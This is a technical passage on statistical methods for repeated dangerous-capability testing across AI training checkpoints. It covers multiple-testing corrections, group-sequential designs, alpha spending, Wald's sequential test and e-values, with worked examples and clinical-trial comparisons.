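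Requiring clearance of every checkpoint has the opposite effect. The probability that a run with a dangerous checkpoint gets through is never more than 4.3%, for any number of looks, because the test would have to be wrong about that particular checkpoint. The developer therefore needs no statistical correction to keep false clearances down, but safe models get held back. Even a model at half the threshold fails at least one look in about 9% of runs, and a model at 15% passes all ten looks in only about one run in 400. A developer with this policy would need far more than 200 attempts per look to avoid spending most of the run under unnecessary restrictions.

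The remaining policy, accepting any one clearance, is dangerous. No developer would write it down, but a team can follow it without meaning to. This happens when a team tests ten release candidates and ships whichever one scores low enough, or reruns a test with slightly different settings after a bad result and reports only the last run. Retraining the model until it passes raises further problems, because the training then responds to the test. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes the same effect in the selection of settings for a finished model. The setting with the lowest measured risk may rank lowest because of the particular test data, while its true risk is well above the minimum.

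A developer could also take an intermediate approach and act only after two alarms in a row. Over ten looks at a model on the threshold, this happens about 2% of the time. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) develops this idea for online monitoring, requiring a result to be significant at several looks, which avoids any assumption about how the results at different looks are correlated. In the running example, the developer could lower the cut-off to 49 and keep the run-wide rate at about 4%. But with the 50-success cut-off, the probability of two alarms in a row at a true rate of 25% is only about 28%. The second alarm also arrives one testing interval after the first, which is a long wait when the interval is a fourfold increase in compute.

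### The same questions at every checkpoint

The assumption that each checkpoint is tested on fresh tasks is often wrong. Developers tend to reuse the same test because good tasks take a lot of work to write and because they want to compare one checkpoint with the next.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set and splits the variance of a score into two parts. One part comes from the choice of questions, which may happen to be easy or hard, and the other from randomness in the model's answers, which may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In his worked example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance.

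If a developer reuses the same questions, and successive checkpoints find the same ones hard, that part of the error is identical at every look. The errors are then correlated, and under Miller's example the correlation is one third. A normal approximation gives the effect on ten looks at a model on the threshold, with a 5% false-alarm rate at each:

| Share of the variance that comes from the choice of questions | Run-wide false-alarm rate over ten looks |
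|---|---|
| None, or fresh questions every time | 40% |
| One third | 30% |
| Four fifths | 15% |
| All of it | 5% |

The last row describes a test in which the model either always solves a task or never does. All ten looks then give the same result, so there is only one chance of a false alarm. Long hacking tasks may be close to this case, but the share has to be measured for each test.

Reusing questions therefore reduces the number of runs with a false alarm. However, a false alarm that does occur tends to recur at the next checkpoint, where it looks like confirmation. If the tests share a third of their variance, ten tests of a model whose ability isn't changing give only about as much information as two and a half independent tests. Misses also persist, so the probability of at least one alarm in three tests at a true rate of 25% falls from 90% to about 82%. If the developer happened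 to draw 200 unusually hard tasks at the start of the run, the results will understate the model's ability at every checkpoint.

Running the test several times on the same questions doesn't solve this. Miller calculates that repeated answers can remove at most two thirds of the variance in his example, because the rest comes from which questions were chosen. Reusing questions does help measure change, because comparing two checkpoints question by question cancels out much of the chance in that choice. In another of his examples, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

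Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally able models answering the same 400 questions and compared every pair, which makes six tests at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, at least one would give a false positive 26.5% of the time, but the rate over 2,000 repetitions was 19.2%. The tests were correlated partly because each model appears in three of the six pairs, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of shared questions. It shows that assuming independence can considerably overstate the chance of at least one false positive, and that this chance can still be almost four times the nominal 5%.

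### Several capabilities at once

Developers test for more than one danger. If they test four domains (say biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and automated AI research) once at each of ten checkpoints, a run includes 40 tests. If all 40 were independent and the model were at the threshold in every domain, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 87%. This is again a worst case, and domains that draw on the same general ability will probably have correlated true rates. But separate tests on separate tasks have independent sampling errors, so no overlap between the tests slows the accumulation of false alarms.

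The problem is worse when a developer doesn't know each test's error rate accurately. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks five statistics for signs of deterioration in a language model, tests each in both directions, and stops at the first alarm. Its false-alarm rate is therefore higher than that of any single test. To keep the combined rate to 5%, each of the ten tests would need a rate of 0.5%, but only two healthy data series were available for calibration, far too few to confirm such a small rate. The monitor did not meet its target on new healthy data. In a separate simulation with 12 independent statistics, thresholds that raised no false alarms on two calibration series had false-alarm rates of between 4% and 58% each on new data, and 98.5% combined.

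The 50-of-200 rule avoids this difficulty because a developer can calculate its error rate exactly. Nobody has a comparable formula for a panel of experts who judge whether a model's laboratory advice is dangerous. A developer can count such a panel as one of 40 tests, but it can't set the panel's false-alarm rate to 0.125%.

### Which correction answers which question

Shaffer writes in the review *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that no one solution will be acceptable for all situations. Some statisticians think that researchers correct for multiple tests too often. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a correction is appropriate for the joint claim that at least one of several null hypotheses is false, but not for separate claims about each hypothesis. By this reasoning, a developer who reports that "checkpoint seven scored above the threshold in hacking" is making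 a claim about one test, and that test's 5% error rate is the right one to quote.

That is fair for reporting, but it doesn't help a developer that has promised to pause after any alarm, because "at least one alarm" is the event that triggers the pause. The pause sets the developer back equally whichever test caused it.

The simplest correction for that situation is Bonferroni's, which divides the total error rate the developer will tolerate by the number of tests. For a total of 5% over ten tests, each test is allowed a 0.5% error rate. The probability of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' individual false-alarm probabilities, so the total stays within 5% whether the tests are independent or correlated. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the correction reduced the false-positive rate from 19.2% to 4.2%. He also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from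 the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before the correction, and three were significant after it.

The correction leads to more misses in a capability test. The table shows its effect on the running example, still with 200 attempts per test.

| Number of tests in the run | Permitted false-alarm rate per test | Successes needed for an alarm | Power at a true rate of 25% | Power at a true rate of 30% |
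|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 53% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 56 | 18% | 75% |
| 40 | 0.125% | 59 | 8% | 59% |

A developer with ten tests can get back to 95% power at a true rate of 30% by making about 320 attempts per test. If it can't afford them, it has to ask whether it would rather have a false alarm or a miss. In a drug trial the usual worry is approving a useless treatment, which is a false positive, and Bonferroni protects against that. In capability testing the false positive costs a delay and the miss may cost much more, so a developer could reasonably leave the cut-off at 50 and accept a 40% worst case. It should then say so. (For repeated looks at accumulating data, Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be, and trial statisticians use planned cut-offs instead.)

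The other common corrections are easiest to compare on one set of results. Suppose a checkpoint gets 53, 52, 51 and 38 successes in four domains, with 200 attempts and a 20% threshold in each. The p-value of a result is the probability of doing at least that well if the true success rate were exactly 20%. The p-values are 1.6%, 2.4%, 3.5% and 67%.

The Bonferroni correction sets a significance threshold of 1.25% for each of the four tests. None of the p-values is that low, so there is no alarm, which seems odd when three of the four domains are so close to that threshold.

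Simes's test uses that pattern. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 1.25%, the next with 2.5%, the next with 3.75% and the largest with 5%. If any p-value is within its limit, the developer concludes that the model is over the threshold in at least one domain. In the example, 2.4% is under 2.5%, so the test gives an alarm, but it doesn't identify the domain. The alarm alone is enough if the response is the same for every domain, such as tighter security for the weights, but not if the developer has to choose between safeguards against biological misuse and safeguards against hacking. The guarantee also holds only for independent tests and some common kinds of positive correlation, whereas Bonferroni's always holds. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive both corrections for testing several dangerous capabilities at once.

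Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, show why detecting that a problem exists is easier than locating it. If several of the tested hypotheses are false, pooling the data lets evidence against the joint null grow several times as fast. But pooling adds no information about whether any particular hypothesis is false. For that question, it can at most remove the penalty for running many tests. Their method accounts separately for the number of hypotheses and the number of looks at the data. In simulations of cancer trials that test one drug on several diseases, it reached its first correct finding with a median of 31% fewer patient outcomes than a Bonferroni rule. They assume independent data streams, which fits separate domains better than successive tests on the same questions.

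The false-discovery rate is, informally, the fraction of all alerts that turn out to be false alarms (*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, 2026). The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses the same limits as Simes's test. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that domain and every domain with a smaller p-value. In the example, that p-value is 3.5%, under its limit of 3.75%, so the developer flags three domains and can expect, on average over many such occasions, at most 5% of what it flags to be false alarms.

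This works well for screening. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) used it to search for differences in behaviour between two versions of a model. In one comparison, the paper tested 135 possible differences and confirmed about 108, of which one would expect around five to be spurious. Somebody reading through the list can tolerate that many errors. The same measure suits the automated monitors that page OpenAI's staff during training, since people stop trusting a pager if most of its alerts are false.

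This method is a poor fit for threshold decisions because the evidence needed in one domain depends on the results in the others. The domain with 51 successes is flagged at 3.5% only because two other domains did slightly better. If the rest had scored 38, its limit would have been 1.25% and it would not have been flagged. A strong hacking score is not a good reason to require less evidence for an alarm about biological weapons.

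Developers face a similar choice with clearances. Farzaneh and Simeone distinguish two guarantees for a set of settings that a test has certified as safe: that the set probably contains no unsafe settings, or that the expected share of unsafe ones is small. For dangerous capabilities, a developer would want the stricter guarantee, since one wrongly cleared model is enough to cause harm. How much correction this takes depends on what the developer claims. If it publishes four separate clearances, one per domain, and the model is on the threshold in all four, the probability that at least one is wrong is 16%, so each test needs a stricter limit. If it claims only that the model is below the threshold in every domain, and only when all four tests clear the model, the probability of a false claim is at most 4.3% without any correction.

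## Group-sequential designs and alpha spending

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary in a clinical trial because successive analyses share data. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians worked out how much looser the cut-offs could be, and how to keep the error guarantee when the analyses did not happen on schedule. They call trial plans that use these methods group-sequential designs. A developer can apply these designs almost unchanged to a single checkpoint. The cut-offs are not valid across a series of checkpoints, but a developer can still divide a fixed error budget among the analyses.

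### One cut-off for every look

Pocock introduced his design in *Group sequential methods in the design and analysis of clinical trials* (1977). Waiting for the last patient before analysing a trial was hard to justify ethically, and analysing after every patient was often impracticable, so he split the patients into equal-sized groups and tested all the accumulated data after each group.

Each test produces a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the observed result and the result expected under the null hypothesis. In a single two-sided test at the 5% level, which allows for a difference in either direction, the cut-off is 1.96. Pocock used one cut-off for all the looks and raised it until the probability of crossing it at least once fell to 5%. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of first crossing the cut-off at each look.

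For five looks, Pocock's cut-off is 2.41, which a single test would exceed by chance 1.58% of the time. Bonferroni's correction would allow only 1% per look. For ten looks, the levels are 1.06% for Pocock and 0.5% for Bonferroni.

In his 1978 article, Pocock applied the rule to a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, as though he had planned five analyses. At the fifth, tumours had responded in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was below 5% but above 1.58%, so he called the difference "interesting but inconclusive".

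To have a 90% chance of detecting the expected difference, a trial with five looks needs up to 21% more patients than a trial with one analysis at the end. If the difference is real, though, the trial usually stops early and needs 31% fewer patients on average. Going from five looks to ten raises the maximum by nearly 6% and lowers the average by less than 3%, so Pocock saw little advantage in more than five.

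### A cut-off that falls

Pocock mentioned making the early tests stricter, but doubted that the benefit would justify the added complexity. O'Brien and Fleming proposed such a design in 1979. With five looks, their cut-off at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k) (DeMets and Lan 1994, *Interim Analysis*). An older, less formal rule from Peto and colleagues used the same very strict cut-off at every interim look and the ordinary cut-off at the end.

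| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming | Peto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

The O'Brien–Fleming design very rarely stops a trial at the first look. This allows its last cut-off to stay close to 1.96, so the trial needs barely more patients than one with a single analysis. Early caution also makes medical sense, because the first patients may not resemble later ones and the first analyses rest on few deaths. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, statisticians argued about the best pattern of cut-offs through the 1980s and 1990s before most came to favour conservative early ones.

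### Spending alpha as information arrives

Both designs require the planners to fix the number of looks and space them evenly. This proved awkward in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. Its monitoring board planned seven meetings and adopted the O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs. At the sixth meeting the z-score for deaths was 2.82 against a cut-off of 2.23, and after long discussion the board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the board had met by the calendar, so the number of new deaths between meetings varied. They also asked how the cut-offs would have worked if the board had called an extra meeting.

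Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, solved this by planning the rate at which a trial uses up its permitted error instead of planning the looks. They measured progress by the information fraction, t, which runs from 0 to 1. In a trial that compares averages, t is the number of patients observed so far divided by the target number. In a survival trial, it is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. A spending function gives the share of alpha, the total permitted false-alarm probability, that the trial may have used by time t. Lan and DeMets proposed three:

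α₁(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

α₂(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

α₃(t) = α × t

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its upper α/2 point, which is 1.96 when α is 5%. The first function gives cut-offs close to O'Brien and Fleming's, the second gives ones close to Pocock's, and the third spends α evenly. The table shows how much of a 5% total each function has spent.

| Information fraction | α₁ (O'Brien–Fleming type) | α₂ (Pocock type) | α₃ (even) |
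|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 4.3% | 4% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The statistician sets the first cut-off so that the chance of crossing it equals the amount the spending function allows by then. Each later cut-off is set so that the chance of crossing for the first time at that look equals the increase in the allowed amount since the previous look. The cut-offs depend on the looks so far, not on how many will follow.

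Suppose a developer plans 200 attempts on one checkpoint, with looks after 100 and 200, and spends a total alpha of 5% evenly over the attempts. The first look uses 2.5%. The count is high, so the testers decide to add a look after 140 attempts. The information fraction is then 0.7, and the spending function allows 3.5% in all. The extra look therefore gets 1%, which leaves 1.5% for the final look.

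The testers might have added the look *because* the count was high. DeMets and Lan report that with the usual spending functions this has little effect on the error rate, even when a strong trend prompts people to more than double the frequency of looks. An unusual function, combined with looks timed to inflate the error rate as much as possible, can double it. The choice of function is fairly arbitrary. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) notes that infinitely many divisions of alpha are valid and calls the standard functions heuristics, though they remain the default in clinical trials and at large technology firms.

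### Two hundred attempts in five batches

These designs assume that every look estimates the same fixed quantity, that each new batch of results is independent of the earlier ones, and that the planners know roughly how much information they will have at the end. Attempts accumulating on one checkpoint can meet all three conditions. The weights do not change during the test, and the developer decides how many attempts to make. The batches are independent if testers run the tasks in random order rather than, for example, quickest first.

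Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) apply a Pocock-type design to AI evaluation in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*. Using the results of 206 vision-language models on a public leaderboard, they found that evaluators who accept a margin of error of ±2.5 points could stop after about a fifth of the usual attempts. They suggest using the method to weed out faulty checkpoints early, among other uses.

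In the running example, the developer could check the results after every 40 attempts. For a one-sided 5% test, Lan and DeMets give the O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs as 3.92, 2.77, 2.26, 1.96 and 1.75. Each cut-off corresponds to a margin of ten more successes than expected from a model at the 20% threshold. The alarm would sound at 18 successes after 40 attempts, 26 after 80, and so on up to 50 after 200. Because successes come in whole numbers and the normal curve is only an approximation, the exact false-alarm rate of this rule is about 6%. Raising the margin to 11 lowers it to 4.3%.

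With that margin, the test still flags a model with a true rate of 30% about 94% of the time, after an average of roughly 130 attempts instead of 200. Testing a safe checkpoint normally takes all 200 attempts, but the testers can stop once an alarm is impossible. A model with four successes after 160 attempts cannot reach 51 by the end, so stopping there saves 40 attempts without changing either error rate.

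The requirement that the maximum number of attempts be known in advance causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose the developer planned a single look, with the alarm at 50 successes in 200 attempts, and has 40 successes after 160. That rate of 25% is worrying, but the remaining 40 attempts are too few to settle the matter. Adding more attempts and testing at 5% again would inflate the false-alarm rate.

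Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, describe a valid way to extend the test. The developer first calculates the chance, given the data so far, that the original plan would end in an alarm for a model at the threshold. Here an alarm requires at least ten successes in the last 40 attempts, and a model at the threshold has a 27% chance of reaching that. The developer can then replace those 40 attempts with any new test whose false-alarm rate is at most 27%, such as 200 fresh attempts with an alarm at 44 successes. The overall false-alarm rate stays at or below 4.9%, and the chance of catching a model with a true rate of 25% from this point rises from 56% to 86%. Brannath and Fischer prove that such redesigns are equivalent to tests based on e-values, which let a tester stop or continue at any time.

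### When the model changes between looks

A series of checkpoints breaks the first condition, since each checkpoint is a different model with its own success rate. *Chiseling* (2025), a paper on finding subgroups in data, distinguishes sequential testing, which weighs accumulating evidence about one fixed hypothesis, from online testing, which decides on a stream of different hypotheses as they arrive. "Checkpoint seven's success rate is at or below 20%" and the same claim about checkpoint eight are different hypotheses, since one can be true while the other is false.

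A developer who ignores this and pools the data could miss that the current model is over the threshold. Suppose the true success rate rises in equal steps from 3% at the first of ten checkpoints to 30% at the last. With 200 attempts at each, the developer expects 330 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 16.5%, which looks comfortably safe although the current model is far over the threshold.

The developer might instead keep each checkpoint's data separate and borrow only the trial cut-offs, but the cut-offs are then too loose. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the z-scores at successive looks follow a joint normal distribution whose correlations depend only on the information fractions. Z-scores from checkpoints tested on fresh tasks have no such correlation. If the developer uses Pocock's ten-look level of 1.06% at ten checkpoints, the run-wide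 false-alarm rate for a model at the threshold is 10%, twice the intended figure. The five O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs give about 7% over five checkpoints.

The O'Brien–Fleming pattern has a worse fault here, a first cut-off that is too strict. That cut-off, 4.56, corresponds to 66 successes in 200 attempts, which a model with a true rate of 30% would reach only 20% of the time. In a trial this strictness does little harm, because a strong early result also counts towards the next analysis. In training, a strong result at checkpoint one does not count towards the test of checkpoint two, so the tests would probably miss a dangerous early model.

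A spending function can still be used for tests during training. A developer could define t as the share of planned training compute used so far and spend a 5% false-alarm rate evenly over t. With looks at a quarter of the compute, at half and at the end, it would have 1.25%, 1.25% and 2.5% to spend. It would have to run each look as a separate test at that false-alarm rate, without the looser thresholds that overlapping data allow in a trial. The shares can never add up to more than 5%, so the overall false-alarm rate stays within 5% even if the developer times its looks in response to earlier results, provided it draws fresh tasks each time.

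### A budget for ten looks

Dividing a 5% overall false-alarm rate equally among ten looks gives each look 0.5%. This is Bonferroni's correction again, and it sets the alarm at 56 successes in 200 attempts. Making up for the lost power takes 320 attempts per look, or 3,200 over the run instead of 2,000. No more elaborate formula helps much, because Bonferroni's correction is almost exact for independent tests. The largest equal share that keeps the overall rate at 5% is 0.512%, which leaves the cut-off at 56.

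A dangerous model that stays in training gets tested more than once, which reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. If a model reaches a true rate of 25% at the seventh checkpoint and stays there, it faces four tests. The chance that at least one of them catches it is 95% with the alarm at 50 and about 55% with the alarm at 56. If testing went on indefinitely, raising the alarm from 50 to 56 would increase the average wait for the first alarm from about two looks to between five and six.

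The shares of alpha need not be equal. A model's abilities usually grow during training, so the developer could give each of the first five looks 0.1% and each of the last five 0.9%. The cut-off would then be 59 successes at the early looks, which would detect a model with a true success rate of 30% about 59% of the time, and 55 at the later looks, which would detect it 80% of the time. This split makes it more likely that the developer will miss a model that becomes dangerous early. The developer has to choose the split before the run starts, because moving alpha to a look after seeing a suspicious score would void the guarantee.

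### A budget that never runs out

Many developers cannot say how many looks there will be, and using the same level at every look then offers no protection in the long run. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) makes this point about a robot-learning system that keeps training new versions and tests each one before adopting it. The sum of the tests' error rates is an upper bound on the overall chance of error. With a constant level, that sum eventually reaches 100%, which takes 20 tests at 5% each, and the bound is then worthless.

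The solution is to give each look a smaller share of alpha than the last, with the shares never adding up to more than the total. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) states the general rule for trials that add new treatments as they go. The shares can be any infinite series of non-negative numbers that sums to 1. Bonferroni's correction is the special case in which the planners know the maximum number of tests and divide alpha equally among them.

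The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to π²/6, about 1.645. A developer with a 5% budget can therefore give look k a false-alarm rate of 5% ÷ (1.645 × k²), and the rates will add up to no more than 5% however long the run lasts. The table applies this to the running example with 200 attempts at each look.

| Look | Permitted false-alarm rate | Successes needed for an alarm | Chance of catching a 30% model |
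|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 52 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 55 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 57 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 59 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 61 | 47% |
| 25 | 0.005% | 64 | 29% |

At the tenth look, getting back to roughly 95% would take about 470 attempts. The robot-learning system uses shares that shrink slightly more slowly (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on), which leaves the tenth look 0.045% instead of 0.03%. It also passes a test's share on to the next test whenever it adopts a new version. A developer could likewise reuse the share of a look that ended in an alarm, for example to test the same model against a higher threshold. This works because a true alarm uses up none of the error budget, and after a false alarm the run has already had the error that the budget limits.

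If the number of looks is unlimited, the share of the 5% given to each look must eventually shrink towards zero, so the test becomes least sensitive late in the run, when the model is usually most capable. Capping the number of looks avoids this. If the developer commits to at most 25 looks, each gets 0.2%, the alarm threshold is 58 successes throughout, and every look has a 65% chance of catching a model with a true success rate of 30%. A 26th look would have no budget left. A developer that cannot commit to a cap could start a new budget at each stage of development, but the 5% would then apply to each stage rather than to the whole run.

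### Whether to correct a safety alarm at all

The argument against any correction is that a stricter cut-off protects the training schedule but makes a dangerous model harder to flag. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes alpha spending for agents that rewrite themselves, warns that controlling the error rate does not guarantee that the test will accept good updates. It lists the drawbacks as extra testing, delay and missed improvements. When the test is for a capability threshold, the same loss of statistical power means that dangerous capabilities are missed.

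As a rough calculation, suppose one checkpoint in a hundred has a true rate of 25% and all the others are exactly at the threshold, the worst case for false alarms. Lowering the cut-off from 56 to 50 raises the false-alarm rate by 4.5 percentage points and the chance of catching the dangerous checkpoint by 34. The lower cut-off is then better if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm, or about 130 times if only one checkpoint in a thousand is dangerous. If a false alarm means a pause of a few days and a miss means help with a biological weapon, either ratio seems easy to exceed. This is less clear if the pause delays a major training run by months.

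*Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) makes the standard medical case for correction, arguing that the main objections rest on errors about statistical inference, such as equating all correction with Bonferroni's often inefficient version. A different correction would help a developer little here, because Bonferroni's is already close to efficient when checkpoints are independent. The article is also about biomedical research, where a false claim is usually the more serious error, and even trial statisticians often accept looser boundaries for harm than for benefit.

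False alarms can make a test less protective. If they stop two in five training runs, the developer will probably soften its response, or keep the rule on paper and explain the alarms away. Nobody knows how fast this would happen at an AI company, but a test with a 95% chance of raising an alarm offers little protection if nobody acts on the alarm.

The developer can restore the lost power by running more attempts or, where attempts take a lot of time or compute, reserve the strict limit for the most disruptive response. Suppose 50 or more successes in 200 attempts trigger only a second test of the same checkpoint on 200 fresh tasks, with tighter security during that test. The developer pauses training only if the second test yields 48 or more successes. A model at the threshold then has a 4.9% × 9.4% chance, or just under 0.5%, of triggering a pause at a single look.

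| Rule at each checkpoint | Chance of a false pause over ten looks | Chance of catching a 25% model at one look | Chance of catching a 30% model at one look | Attempts per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at 50 of 200 | 40% | 53% | 95% | 200 |
| Pause at 56 of 200 | 4% | 18% | 75% | 200 |
| Pause at 84 of 320 | 4% | 32% | 94% | 320 |
| Retest at 50 of 200, pause at 48 of a fresh 200 | 5% | 34% | 93% | 200, or 400 after an alarm |

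The retest does about as well as the 320-attempt rule and uses far fewer attempts, because a model at the threshold needs the second test at only one look in twenty. It also works well with a false-alarm budget for an open-ended run. At the tenth look of the 1/k² schedule, the developer can keep 50 successes as the trigger for a retest and pause if the second test gives 56 or more. This raises the chance of catching a model with a 30% success rate from 47% to 72%.

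The retest needs a pool that can supply 200 unseen tasks at short notice. Even then, any single look fails to trigger a pause for a 25% model about two-thirds of the time. The first-stage alarm goes off for such a model 53% of the time, so much of the protection depends on what the developer does between the alarm and the second result.

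## Tests that can stop at any time

Group-sequential designs need a maximum number of attempts set in advance and allow only a few looks at the results. Other tests let the developer check the results after every attempt and stop once they are clear enough. The oldest of these prescribes exactly when to stop. Newer ones let the developer stop for any reason, and can carry evidence from one checkpoint to the next even though the model has changed in between.

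### Wald's test, attempt by attempt

Abraham Wald, a statistician working on quality control, published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It compares two specific hypotheses, which in the running example could be a true success rate of 20% (the threshold) and a true rate of 30% (which the developer particularly wants to catch). After each attempt, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are at 30% than at 20%. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and a failure multiplies it by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Adding natural logarithms is easier than multiplying, so the tester can add 0.405 for each success and subtract 0.134 for each failure.

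The tester continues as long as the sum stays between two limits. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, Wald's upper limit is ln((1 − β)/α) and his lower limit is ln(β/(1 − α)). With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to likelihood ratios of 19 and 1/19. Eight successes in a row would end the test with an alarm, and 23 failures in a row would end it without one.

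| Attempts so far | Successes that raise an alarm | Successes that end the test without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 or more | None yet |
| 40 | 16 or more | 4 or fewer |
| 100 | 31 or more | 19 or fewer |
| 200 | 56 or more | 44 or fewer |

The average length of the test is the sum's average final value divided by its average change per attempt. At a true rate of 30%, the sum ends near 2.94 in 95% of tests and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so its average final value is about 2.65. It rises by an average of 0.028 per attempt, so the test takes 94 attempts on average. The same calculation for a true rate of 20% gives 103. The fixed test needs 200 attempts for the same error rates.

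The next table repeats the calculation for other true rates and for a stricter test with a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the level for each of ten looks under Bonferroni's correction. The actual averages are up to 10% higher than the table shows because the formula ignores the small overshoot at the last attempt.

| True success rate | Average attempts, 5% false alarms and 5% misses | Average attempts, 0.5% false alarms and 5% misses |
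|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 38 |
| 20% | 103 | 115 |
| 25% | 159 | 292 |
| 30% | 94 | 172 |
| Fixed test with the same error rates | 200 | 320 |

The stricter test takes hardly any extra attempts when the model is well below the threshold. Ten such tests of a model with a true rate of 10% would take about 380 attempts in all, compared with 3,200 for ten fixed tests, and the run-wide false-alarm rate would still be about 5%. The test is slowest when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. At a true rate of 25%, about three in ten of the ordinary tests would still be undecided after 200 attempts, so a developer has to decide in advance what to do if the attempts run out.

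*AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether a software agent has become worse after a change. It cites the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, which states that no test with the same two error rates needs fewer trials on average under either hypothesis. Its worked example requires a pass rate of 90% and aims to detect a drop to 80%. A fixed-length test needs about 109 trials. The paper gives the sequential test's average as 52 trials if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has become worse. The 34 seems too low, since Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases. A saving of about half also agrees better with the running example.

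A model with a true rate of 22% would end the test without an alarm about 85% of the time, so the lack of an alarm doesn't clear a model. To clear one, the tester sets 20% as the null hypothesis and a lower rate, such as 10%, as the alternative. A model with a true rate of 10% is then cleared after about 72 attempts on average, while a test with a fixed number of attempts and 5% error rates needs roughly 135.

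A test that needs fewer attempts does not always finish sooner. A developer that runs 200 long hacking tasks in parallel gets all the results at about the same time, after it has already used the computing power. Running the tasks in batches of 20 and checking after each batch recovers part of the saving.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Wald's likelihood ratio is an example, and a betting game shows why. Suppose a gambler suspects the model is over the threshold, and a bookmaker believes its success rate is 20%. At that rate, fair odds on a success are 4 to 1. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets an eighth of her money on success at every attempt. A success turns each dollar into $1.50, and a failure leaves 87.5 cents of it. Wald's test multiplies the likelihood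 ratio by the same factors, so her money in dollars always equals the likelihood ratio.

If the model's true rate is exactly 20%, each bet multiplies her money by an average of 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. At 15%, the average is 0.97. She therefore cannot expect a profit at any rate the null hypothesis allows, so a large profit is evidence against that hypothesis.

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) states the resulting guarantee, known as Ville's inequality. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that her money *ever* reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has $20. If she got there more than 5% of the time, she would leave with more than $1 on average (20 × 5%), which is impossible in a game with no expected profit. A developer can therefore raise an alarm when the e-value reaches 20 and keep the false-alarm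 rate within 5%, without planning the number of looks or capping the number of attempts. It can also stop when the budget runs out and resume a week later.

This freedom reduces the test's power. With up to 200 attempts, the gambler reaches $20 against a 30% model about 87% of the time, while the fixed test detects that model 95% of the time. Her false-alarm rate over those 200 attempts is only about 2.5%, half the 5% limit. Patra and Jha (2026) similarly found in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that an e-value procedure with a 5% limit produced false positives only 2.2% of the time in simulated studies with 100 interim looks.

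How quickly she reaches $20 also depends on how much she stakes. Staking an eighth of her money is ideal if the true rate is 30%, but at 25% she would need about 2,500 attempts. Staking a sixteenth would cut that to about 400. She can hedge by putting 50 cents on each strategy, since Polson and colleagues prove that an average of such betting processes keeps the guarantee. One half then has to grow 40-fold to reach $20, which takes about 130 attempts at 30% and 500 at 25%.

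The same game can also be used for clearance. Here the bookmaker believes that the rate is 20% or higher, and the gambler bets on failures. If she stakes everything each time, her money grows by a quarter with every failure and passes $20 after 14 failures in a row. But a single success leaves her with nothing to bet on later results. A tester who expects even an occasional success has to stake only part of the money each time.

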